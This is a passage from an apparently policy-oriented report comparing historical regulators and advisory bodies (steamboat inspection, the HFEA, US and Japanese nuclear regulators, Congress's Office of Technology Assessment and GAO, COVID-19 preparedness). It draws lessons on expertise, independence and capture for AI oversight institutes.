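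The HFEA's statute protected it only partly, because a 2011 law let ministers transfer its functions after a consultation. Most respondents wanted to keep the HFEA, and many feared that its expertise would scatter. The Care Quality Commission was struggling with its existing duties, and in 2012 the Commons Public Accounts Committee said that it should not take on the HFEA's as well. Abolition would also have saved little, because clinics paid most of the cost and somebody would still have had to license them. The government dropped the plan in January 2013 and ordered a review of the HFEA's efficiency instead.

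### Why both regulators lasted

Both bodies were hard to close because they issued licences that the law required. Steamboats needed one to carry passengers and clinics needed one to create embryos, so closing either regulator meant finding someone else to issue its licences. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had no such power, and lawmakers closed it in 1995 by ending its funding.

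The people they regulated also had reasons to want them. The steamboat board reported that insurers preferred inspected boats and that former opponents of the law now supported it. Owners of exempt boats asked for inspections. British scientists accepted the HFEA partly because a licence protected them from a public that might otherwise have demanded a ban. An AI regulator could win similar support if customers or insurers valued its approval, but a developer racing to release its next model may see the approval process only as a delay.

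A narrow task probably did more than fee income to help both regulators last. Fees helped the HFEA survive a government that wanted to cut spending, but the steamboat inspectors lasted for decades even though they handed their fees to the Treasury. Each regulator dealt with a few kinds of equipment or treatment, and outsiders could see whether it was doing its job. Frontier models have so many uses that an AI regulator would struggle to define its task as clearly.

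Both technologies changed far more slowly than AI. The western steamboat engine was mature by the end of the 1830s, more than ten years before the inspectors arrived, and a pressure test designed in 1852 was still useful in 1860. The 14-day limit lasted for decades because for most of that time nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. The cyber abilities of the models that AISI tests have been doubling every few months. An AI regulator could not wait six years for Parliament to settle each new question. It would need something closer to the steamboat board's power to write and revise its own rules, which the board used within weeks of its first meeting.

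## Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

Unlike the steamboat inspectors and the HFEA, the first nuclear regulators also had the job of making their industry grow. The American and Japanese governments both wanted nuclear power, and both put the people who checked its safety in the same organisation as the people who promoted it. The United States separated the two in 1975, and Japan did so in 2012, a year after three reactors melted down at Fukushima.

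The United States staffed its nuclear regulator with specialists, while Japan relied much more on career officials from a well-regarded civil service, who spent a few years on nuclear safety and then moved to other work. Comparing the two therefore comes closer than most comparisons to testing specialist expertise against strong general administration.

### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and required the AEC both to encourage it and to regulate its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public "without imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry", according to *Our History*, a page by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the AEC as regulator.

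The AEC had plenty of expertise, since it also developed the country's nuclear weapons and paid for much of its reactor research. But in the 1960s a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant locations were too weak. Reactors were becoming larger and more numerous, and engineers argued bitterly over whether the emergency cooling systems would work. By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

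President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on 11 October 1974, and its two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025). About 6,300 employees went to a new energy research agency and just under 2,000 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body with five commissioners. The NRC describes itself as "focused solely on regulating civilian nuclear activities".

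The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, so the split changed the regulator's duties but hardly changed its staff's expertise. If the conflict of interest had been the whole problem, regulation should have improved greatly soon afterward.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The plant released little radiation, and the authorities did not have to order a general evacuation.

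*Three Mile Island*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, compared eight investigations of the accident. Most of the investigators blamed a combination of faulty equipment, poor design, and inadequate training and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important, because its licensing strategy concentrated on big, sudden failures, such as a break in the largest pipe. The accident began with a small leak through a valve that had stuck open. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier. The operators there made a similar mistake and corrected it in time, but the NRC did not clearly warn other plants about the episode.

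President Carter's commission on the accident called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, practices and "above all" its attitudes. It also thought that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived the split. The NRC was a specialist regulator with legal independence, but its experts had concentrated on a different kind of failure and failed to foresee the accident, despite the evidence in the agency's files.

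Afterwards the NRC paid much more attention to operator training, emergency planning, small equipment failures and the operating history of each plant. No American power reactor has since had an accident as serious. Such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence that the reforms worked, but the United States at least had a permanent body to make the reforms and maintain them.

### The complaint that the NRC is too cautious

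Other critics think the NRC learned the wrong lesson. Devanney, in *TMI Lessons*, objects that the investigators assumed such an accident was intolerable, although it did no detectable radiation harm to the public. A regulator whose only job is to prevent accidents has a strong incentive to demand more safety features and little incentive to consider their cost. The public will blame it for a meltdown, but not for the deaths from air pollution when a coal plant runs for twenty more years because a utility gave up on a reactor.

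The licensing record partly supports this complaint. The American company NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016, and the NRC finished certifying it in January 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million on the process. Ten months after the certification, the company and its customers cancelled the first planned plant because its expected cost had risen and too few utilities had agreed to buy the power.

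At Vogtle in Georgia, the site of the newest large American reactors, construction took longer than licensing. The NRC took about four years to license the two reactors, from 2008 to 2012. The builders then took more than eleven years to finish both, at over $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. Poor planning and the bankruptcy of the main contractor explain much of the overrun. The four years understate the NRC's effect, because builders also need approval to change a licensed design, which can slow construction. There is good evidence that the NRC makes reactors slower and more expensive to develop, but it is much less clear that the NRC is the main reason the United States builds so few.

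Congress accepted part of the complaint in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The law required the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy, a goal close to the AEC's in 1954. It also lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and gave the NRC "additional tools to strengthen the NRC workforce", according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. Congress evidently thought that a faster regulator would need more good specialists and that ordinary federal hiring rules made them hard to hire.

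President Trump went further in May 2025 with an executive order requiring the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, reorganise its staff and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In the order, he complained that only two reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. This is true, but American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

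The NRC has become quicker. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, months ahead of schedule, and the NRC issued the construction permit in early 2026. It will take years to find out whether faster reviews are worse, because the plants have to be built and run first. The effect on independence was easier to see. A president changed the NRC's priorities and membership within a month, despite the founding statute that had sustained it for fifty years.

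### Japan's regulator before 2011

Japan set up its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. A report summarised by Science 2.0 calls METI "an aggressive advocate" for the technology at home and abroad. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission checked NISA's work, but it had few staff and little direct power over the electricity companies.

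Officials in Japanese ministries usually change posts every two or three years. Someone at NISA might have come from trade policy and might go on to promote the reactors they had just inspected. Rotation gives officials a broad view and contacts in many departments, and it can stop them from growing too close to one industry. But engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plants, could spend whole careers on reactors, and newly arrived officials were in a poor position to argue with them.

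By the usual measures, NISA was part of a very capable government. The World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which combines surveys and expert ratings of public services, the civil service and policymaking, put Japan in roughly the top 15 per cent of countries in 2010, close to the United States. Japan was also unusually well prepared for earthquakes. When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, automatic systems stopped the bullet trains in the region, and no passengers died. But like the scores for pandemic preparedness, a national effectiveness score is an average, so one weak office barely affects it.

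### A warning that stayed inside the company

The earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out nearly all its power. Without power the operators could not cool the reactors, and three melted down. Some TEPCO employees had calculated that such a tsunami could occur, but the company said afterwards that its employees could not have imagined one. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reconstructs what happened from evidence that became public in trials between 2017 and 2019.

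In 2002 a government earthquake research body warned that a magnitude 8 earthquake, of a type that causes large tsunamis, could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO had assumed that no such earthquake would occur there. In 2006 NISA asked the electricity companies to check their plants against new guidelines, which covered rare but plausible tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided they would have to use the 2002 warning. Using the warning, a TEPCO subsidiary calculated in spring 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at a site 10 metres above the sea.

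The engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the warning, and to keep the old assumption until the society had finished. One of the engineers' managers saw this as "buying time". In 2009 the engineers asked for a team from several departments to work on tsunami defences, and TEPCO turned that down too. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of nearly that height arrived.

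TEPCO's managers have a partial defense. Experts disagreed about the 2002 warning, and Japanese courts acquitted three former executives, including Muto, of criminal negligence, finding that the tsunami was not foreseeable enough. TEPCO might not have finished a seawall by 2011 even if it had started in 2008, but it could have waterproofed the rooms that held its electrical equipment, or put spare generators on higher ground, much sooner.

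NISA asked the right question in 2006 and then waited almost five years without getting a full answer. To set a deadline and enforce it, its officials needed enough knowledge to see why the answer was urgent, and enough independence to displease TEPCO and their own ministry. They did not need to know how to calculate the height of a tsunami themselves.

### What the parliamentary inquiry found

Japan's parliament set up its own commission of inquiry, known as NAIIC, which reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In a passage that Okuyama quotes, it denounced a management culture at TEPCO that "had a large influence on the government regulatory agencies" but left them to take responsibility.

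NAIIC traced much of this to the regulators knowing less than the companies. They lacked the expertise to judge what the companies told them, so they came to depend on the companies and put off rules the companies disliked. This is *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribery, because an official who cannot check an engineer's claim, and who will leave the post in two years, finds it easiest to accept the claim.

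In the early 1990s, for example, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. It decided they did not need to, and had the electricity companies help write the justification. Stricter rules might still not have prevented the Fukushima accident, because the tsunami wrecked so much equipment at once, but the operators would have had a better idea of what to do.

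After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American regulator, the NRC, ordered nuclear plants to plan for losing large areas to explosions or fire, including how to cool a reactor with portable equipment. Japan's regulator, NISA, learned of these measures from the Americans but did not pass them on to TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the 2011 accident there, thought the measures might have prevented it if TEPCO had adopted them.

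NISA did little better once the accident began. Its director-general, Nobuaki Terasaka, had trained in economics and struggled to explain the reactors to the prime minister, Naoto Kan. Its inspectors left the plant as the crisis worsened. Kan also consulted Haruki Madarame, a nuclear engineering expert who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission. Madarame assured him that there would be no hydrogen explosion, but the building around the first reactor blew up on 12 March. His mistake suggests that Terasaka's background does not fully explain the poor response, since the government also had a specialist advising it.

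### Expertise, independence or crisis management?

According to Insurance Journal (2016), the investigations blamed complacency, poor crisis management, outdated safety standards and collusion between the regulators and the industry. The differences between these failures matter to a funder because each has a different remedy. More specialists would help if NISA did not know enough, and a change in the law would help if it was not free to act. Much broader reform might be needed if the government could not manage an emergency.

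NAIIC most clearly supports the view that NISA lacked expertise. The government's own Investigation Committee agreed that the problem was serious, and its *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012) recommended that the next regulator offer lifetime careers, better working conditions and long practical training. The report also noted that limits on staff numbers affected every Japanese government body, so a general rule was holding back the specialists. But TEPCO already had the most important information, an estimate of how high a tsunami could be, and its managers had overruled the people who produced it.

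The lack of independence is therefore the better explanation for the failure to prepare. The report described by Science 2.0 supports it most directly, because it describes people moving between jobs at NISA and in the industry, and a policy that let operators apply some rules voluntarily. The American National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) puts more weight on Japan's weak "safety culture", meaning the shared habits that lead people to put safety first and question assumptions. The two explanations are compatible, because a regulator captured by the industry will do little to improve a company's habits. Independence is not enough on its own, however, since the NRC was already independent when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979.

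Poor crisis management explains more of what happened after the flood. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations found that the emergency centre near the plant became unusable because its planners had not adequately considered radioactive contamination. The emergency manual did not provide for an earthquake and a nuclear accident at the same time. Evacuation plans covered only the area within 8 to 10 kilometres of a plant, but the government had to evacuate everyone within 20. The government also failed to give residents timely forecasts of where the radiation would spread. Better management might have saved two of the reactors, whose cooling kept working for more than a day after the tsunami.

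Some of these failures lay outside NISA. Japan had made NISA, a specialist agency, responsible for preparing for nuclear accidents, and the country's very good general disaster system then largely left that work to NISA. The investigators wanted the Central Disaster Management Council, which dealt with earthquakes and other disasters, to consider nuclear plants in its own policies too.

### The new authority

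Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which has five commissioners and is attached to the environment ministry instead of METI. The law restricts transfers of NRA officials to parts of government that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions for the first five years. The rule exists because an inspector who expects to return to METI may hesitate to shut down a reactor METI wants to run. In 2014 the NRA absorbed a separate technical organisation with several hundred staff, which gave it many more engineers of its own.

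The NRA has shown that it can refuse an operator. In 2024 it found that the Tsuruga-2 reactor did not meet its standards because the agency could not rule out an active fault under the building. The industry forum JAIF's *Keidanren Publishes Its Chairman’s Vision of Japan’s Future* lists the decision. This was the first rejection since the new standards took effect in 2013.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) gained independence faster than expertise. In January 2016 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the NRA and called the inspection system "very complex and very rigid", according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016). Inspectors were not free to go wherever they wanted whenever they wanted. Fox News reported that Japan had 150 inspectors, who took a two-week course, while the United States had 1,000, who trained for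 two years. The United States had about 100 reactors and Japan a little over 40, so on these figures the United States had nearly three times as many inspectors per reactor.

An earlier IAEA team had criticized Japan's inspections in 2007, and Japan had done nothing. This time the NRA promised to nearly double its inspection staff, send some of them to the United States for training and change the law. A new inspection system began in 2020. NISA and the NRA received similar criticism from the IAEA and only the NRA acted on it, which is the best evidence that the NRA works better than NISA did.

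The NRA may have overcorrected by keeping too much distance from the companies. A later IAEA team encouraged it to talk to them more, and the team's leader said that frequent communication "does not compromise regulatory independence". Distance makes a regulator harder to capture, but it also means the regulator hears less about problems inside the plants. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), the ten-year review to which Okuyama contributed, criticises "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats any operator that completes them as safe. This approach could replace the old myth of safety with a new one.

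The IAEA reviewed Japan again in early 2026 and sent its report in May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). The NRA has not yet had to handle a major accident. Most of Japan's reactors stood idle for much of the agency's first decade, while the country burned more imported gas and coal. The NRA's safety record is therefore weaker evidence of how well it regulates than it would be if the plants had been running.

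### Transfer and capture

Japan's general competence helped with the parts of the disaster that resembled earlier ones, such as stopping the trains. It did not enable officials to tell the prime minister what was happening inside a reactor, or to make TEPCO act on the 2008 calculation. This is evidence against the idea that a well-run government will cope with any technology. The American case is a reason not to claim too much for specialists either, because the NRC's knowledge of large pipe breaks transferred poorly to a small leak in the same kind of reactor.

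Preparation for one kind of disaster seems most useful in another when it deals with consequences instead of causes. The NRC's measures against terrorism might have helped with a tsunami, since in both cases the operators have to cool a reactor after losing most of their equipment. The equivalent for AI might be a practised way to shut off a compromised system or run a hospital without its network, whatever caused the failure. Much of that work falls to ordinary departments, although specialists have to tell them which failures to expect.

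Specialist bodies are especially at risk of capture, and expertise protects them only partly. AISI can judge what a company shows it, which NISA often could not, but it depends on the company for access to a model before release. TEPCO kept its tsunami figure from NISA for almost three years. A body that relies on cooperation has no good way to discover that a company is withholding such a result.

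Copying Japan's limit on officials' later jobs would also cause problems for AI institutes, because they recruit from the companies they test and many of their staff will expect to go back. A strict ban would make an institute more independent but probably much worse at hiring. Higher pay and long public careers, of the kind the Japanese investigators recommended, would reduce the conflict between independence and hiring, but they need decades of funding.

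## The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, federal agencies proposed expensive technical programmes to the US Congress, and most of the experts who testified about them worked for the agencies. Japan's nuclear inspectors were later in much the same position with TEPCO. Charles Mosher, a Republican congressman, complained in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' expertise. That October, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Congress closed the office in 1995, even though the congressman who managed the cut said that OTA had "done a good job".

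### How OTA produced a report

Twelve members of Congress governed OTA, three from each party in each chamber. This board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss them early. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a committee chair could request a study, the board could order one, or the director could propose one after consulting the board. Ordinary members of Congress could not request a study.

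For each full study, OTA convened a panel of specialists and interested groups, hired contractors for knowledge its own staff lacked, and sent the draft to outside reviewers. Reppert (1988), in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player*, counted about 30 studies under way at any time, with 15 to 20 new ones each year. A study took about 18 months and usually ran to 300 pages or more. OTA then had 145 people and a budget of $16.6 million. Dividing that budget by the number of new studies gives roughly $1 million each, which includes the cost of OTA's short papers, briefings and testimony. Its reports set out policy options without recommending one. The law barred OTA from running laboratories, so, unlike AISI, it could not test a technology itself.

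From 1985, Congress limited OTA to 143 staff. Some official staff figures for the early 1990s are as high as 210, probably because they include contractors. The budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, about $33 million in 2019 prices. OTA published around 750 documents in total, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

Most specialist bodies deal with one technology, but OTA covered them all. It began with energy, just as the 1973 oil embargo started, and by the early 1980s it had moved into arms control and national security. Its permanent staff knew how to organise a study and relied on outside specialists, consulting as many as 1,500 outsiders in some years, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). This is good evidence that skill in organising expert advice carries over from one subject to another, at least when a study can take 18 months.

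OTA took most of a decade to win the trust of both parties. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), board members at first placed their own aides in the office. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking OTA over. The board then stopped choosing staff and panel members. John Gibbons, the director from 1979, kept the office out of party disputes as far as he could.

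### Missile defence and synthetic fuels

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. In April 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought a near-perfect shield was too remote a prospect to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon said the paper was full of errors and asked OTA to withdraw it. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had three analysts review the paper. They supported Carter, and OTA refused to withdraw it. OTA could refuse because it worked for Congress. The American AI testing centre lacked that protection when the White House moved to control it more closely in 2026.

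OTA returned to the subject in its report *SDI* (1988), after almost two years of work. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported OTA's conclusion that the shield would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used. OTA's own wording was milder. It saw a "significant probability" of such a failure, mainly because nobody could be confident that the software would work.

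The reports were widely quoted, but it is hard to find a decision they changed. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that Congress had already cut Reagan's SDI request for fiscal 1987 from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, so the 1988 report cannot explain that cut. Carter's paper may have contributed, but other scientists were also publishing sceptical studies, and many members were angry about the administration's new reading of a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. By 1988 an OTA manager could say that the paper's main findings had become conventional wisdom. OTA seems to have been right early, and it gave members who already doubted SDI a respected source to cite.

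The evidence on synthetic fuels is weaker still. OTA's last annual report lists the Energy Security Act of 1980, which set up a federal corporation to subsidise fuel made from coal and oil shale, among the bills it helped Congress debate. That doesn't show that OTA changed the outcome, and Congress passed the act anyway. Congress abolished the corporation about five years later, but by then falling oil prices had made synthetic fuels look like a bad investment regardless of OTA's views.

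OTA was proud that opposing sides cited the same reports, as they did in the debates on the North American Free Trade Agreement. This suggests the reports were fair, but a report that both sides can use will seldom settle the argument. According to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, OTA's reports had a clear and identifiable impact only "occasionally". Kennedy claimed that OTA had saved the government many times what it cost, but his farewell letter to the board gave no examples.

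### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. On 27 July 1995, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a spending bill that ended OTA (Sternberg, *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*). The office closed at the end of September.

Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, argued that OTA duplicated other agencies. The General Accounting Office, which audits government for Congress, and the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, both had some scientific staff. Later events count against his argument, because neither agency took over OTA's long studies in the years after it closed, and from 2001 Congress was asking the General Accounting Office to learn how to do them.

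The complaint about speed was fairer. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee, said reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. In *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), OTA's director partly conceded this but pointed out that staff gave interim advice when asked. Each Congress lasts two years, so a chair who requested a study in the first month might receive it just before the next election. Such a schedule would be even worse for AI, because models' cyber abilities would double almost four times in 18 months at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026.

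Some conservatives also thought OTA was biased. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* accused OTA staff of putting discrediting the Strategic Defense Initiative ahead of objective analysis, although it generally praised the office's quality controls. Democrats had controlled the House, and so half the committees that could request studies, throughout OTA's life, so the choice of subjects may have leaned their way even if the analysis did not. But Amo Houghton, Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley, all Republicans who sat on OTA's board, tried to save it in 1995. Board members had chosen to serve, so they were probably friendlier to OTA than average, but they had also seen far more of its work than its critics had.

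OTA had survived these complaints under earlier Congresses, but in 1995 it also lacked defenders. Many of the new members had never used it, and they could not have requested a study unless they chaired a committee. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," said Gibbons. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), adds that OTA had a less formal part in making law than its sister agencies. No bill had to wait for an OTA report, whereas the Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of bills, and Congress would notice at once if those estimates stopped.

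OTA was also very easy to cut because it had its own line in the budget, about $22 million a year, and Congress could close it without reorganising anything else. The saving was less than one per cent of what Congress spent on itself, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025). Houghton proposed moving OTA into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million and about 140 of its 190 posts. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would damage the research service, and the final law did not include the merger.

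### A law without a budget

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so OTA still has a legal structure, a list of duties and the right to demand information from federal agencies, but it has had no staff for 31 years. The bill to put the American AI testing centre into law would not prevent the centre from losing all its staff in the same way.

Congress has revived a small office before. In 1995 it also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on their procedures, and in 2009 it brought the conference back with $1.5 million. OTA's supporters have come close only once, in 2019, when the House approved $6 million but the final spending law left the money out. A House bill to modernise the office attracted 51 co-sponsors that year, 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after.

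The latest attempt came in the last week of October 2026. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that Mark Takano, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. Its co-sponsors include Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill for the AI testing centre. Congress had about two months left to pass Takano's bill, which specifies no funding. The most recent funding request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's final budget, adjusted for inflation.

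The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. This would address the old complaint that OTA was slow, but two weeks is too short for the panels and outside reviews that made people trust OTA. Some of the staff could be scientists on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. They would bring fresh knowledge, but many would leave before a study like OTA's was finished.

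Supporters say AI has made Congress's need for independent technical help urgent. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) points out that AI companies' lobbyists are offering Congress draft bills, while the independent help available includes fellowships that place technologists in members' offices. The need may be real, but Congress could meet it without OTA and has been trying to for more than twenty years.

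### Putting the experts inside the audit office

The audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published its first technology assessment in 2002, on using biometrics at the border. By April 2020 it had published 16, fewer than one a year. In January 2019, with encouragement from Congress, it set up a larger team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team started with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140. *The Return of Science and Technology Assessment for Congress*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, later counted 94, at least 61 of them with advanced degrees in technical subjects.

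| | OTA in the late 1980s | GAO's science team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 145 | 94 at the later count |
| Full assessments | 15–20 started a year | About 6 published a year, 2019–25 |
| Other work | Short papers, briefings, testimony | Audits of science programmes, two-page explainers, technical help for committees |
| Governed by | Board split equally between the parties | Head of GAO |
| Legal basis for assessments | Its own statute | Instructions in budget reports |
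| Money | Its own budget line | A share of GAO's budget |

The team produces fewer assessments because it also audits federal science programmes, writes guides to estimating costs and develops new auditing methods. Some of this work may be more useful to Congress than another 300-page study. In September 2025, for example, the team published a two-page explainer on AI agents, which a busy member might read. But two pages are too few to assess whether a weapon's software will work.

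The best-known independent assessment is the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), which Congress requested. The academy's panel supported GAO's new team but thought GAO would have to change its organisation and operating policies, because judging a technology's future is different from auditing how a programme has performed. It also recommended a science adviser's office for Congress. It did not consider reviving OTA, because Congress had chosen not to for nearly 25 years. The GAO team was less than a year old, so the review mostly assessed its plans.

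The panel's most useful finding was that Congress had fewer people to read technical advice and turn it into law, because the number of committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015. The panel called this a problem of absorptive capacity, in Cohen and Levinthal's sense. If the panel was right, a revived OTA could write excellent reports that nobody on the committees had time to use, and some of the money would do more good paying for ordinary committee staff.

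The Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, two groups that work on reforming Congress, doubted that GAO, an audit office, could handle questions of values or look far ahead. The American Action Forum, a think tank, noted that GAO's reports offered fewer policy options than OTA's had. Both judgements date from the team's early days, and GAO has since started an annual report on emerging technologies.

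### Does a larger host protect its experts?

GAO has now been assessing technology for 24 years, slightly longer than OTA operated. No statute established this work, and in several years Congress gave GAO no instructions about it. Such a small programme could survive inside a large agency because nobody had to vote for it separately. Because it drew so little attention, it could also continue to produce less than one report a year for most of that time.

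Placing experts inside an existing agency also exposes them to attacks on that agency. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that it would have to lose 63 per cent of its staff, stop the work committees had requested and concentrate on what the law required. He said he would also curtail investment in science and technology. Technology assessment is especially vulnerable to such a cut because no law requires GAO to do it.

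The team was still operating in July 2026, when the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) proposed making it a permanent part of GAO by law. The same commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the science adviser's office the academy had recommended seven years earlier. The team would probably be better protected by a legal duty to assess technology, combined with GAO's budget and administration, than by either the statute OTA had or GAO's current informal arrangement.

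Britain founded a cheaper office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, in 1989 and made it a permanent part of Parliament in 2001. It is one of several offices abroad that copied or adapted OTA's approach. For much of its history it has had only about a dozen permanent staff, less than a tenth of OTA's number, plus doctoral students on short placements. Its best-known product is a four-page briefing. Closing such a small office would never have saved much money, but it was also too small to carry out a two-year study of the software for a missile shield.

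## COVID-19: did general government capacity carry over to a new crisis?

What Congress lost by closing OTA is hard to judge because no second Congress kept the office and faced the same decisions. COVID-19 allows a better comparison because the virus reached almost every country within a few months. Governments of very different quality had to find cases, persuade people to stay at home and obtain vaccines that did not yet exist. If general competence carries over to a new technical crisis, well-run governments should have done better.

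### The countries that looked best prepared

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases in Wuhan, three American and British organisations published the Global Health Security Index. They gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for its readiness for an epidemic, based on 140 questions in six categories. Four categories covered preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, and treating the sick. The other two covered international commitments and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and public confidence in government. The researchers relied on published information, so a plan could earn points whether or not it would work.

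Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, report that the United States ranked first on the index with 83.5 points and Britain second with 77.9. The United States scored highest in the world for detecting outbreaks, and Britain scored highest for responding to them. By contrast, Maruta and Moyo (2022), in *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*, put the average for 42 African countries at 32 per cent.

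COVID-19 then killed more than 1.1 million Americans and over 230,000 people in Britain, according to De Souza (2026), in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*. Both countries had more deaths per head than Japan or Norway, which had scored lower.

Britain's reputation for being well prepared for a pandemic may have done some harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report in July 2024, and a speaker in a House of Lords debate quoted its finding that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Officials had concentrated on influenza and paid too little attention to a system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating them. The report also concluded that favourable assessments of Britain's preparedness had made ministers and officials complacent.

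### Comparing 177 countries

The most thorough test of whether preparedness helped is *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, Lancet, 2022). The researchers compared infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio (the share of infected people who died) across 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Official counts missed many infections and deaths, so the researchers used estimates based on hospital records, antibody surveys and excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year).

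They then adjusted both outcomes for conditions that a government could not quickly change. For infections, these included the seasons, altitude, population density and national income. For the fatality ratio, age was by far the most important, but they also allowed for income, body weight, smoking, air pollution and some diseases. Finally, they separately tested whether each of 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society was linked to the adjusted outcomes. Because 28 tests would probably produce at least one link by chance, they set a much stricter threshold for statistical significance than usual.

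| Factor | Share of variation in infections explained | Share of variation in fatality ratio explained |
|---|---|---|
| Age of population | Not included | 46.7% |
| Altitude | 5.4% | Not included |
| National income per person | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Trust in government | 7.4% | No significant link |
| Trust in other people | 16.5% | No significant link |
| Preparedness scores | No significant link | No significant link |
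| Government effectiveness | No significant link | No significant link |
| Unexplained | 60.6% | 44.4% |

Neither the overall preparedness scores nor the parts of the index that covered detection and response predicted either outcome. Hospital beds, health spending and access to health care didn't predict them either. The result for government effectiveness is the most direct evidence on general competence. It uses the World Bank index on which Japan had scored well before Fukushima.

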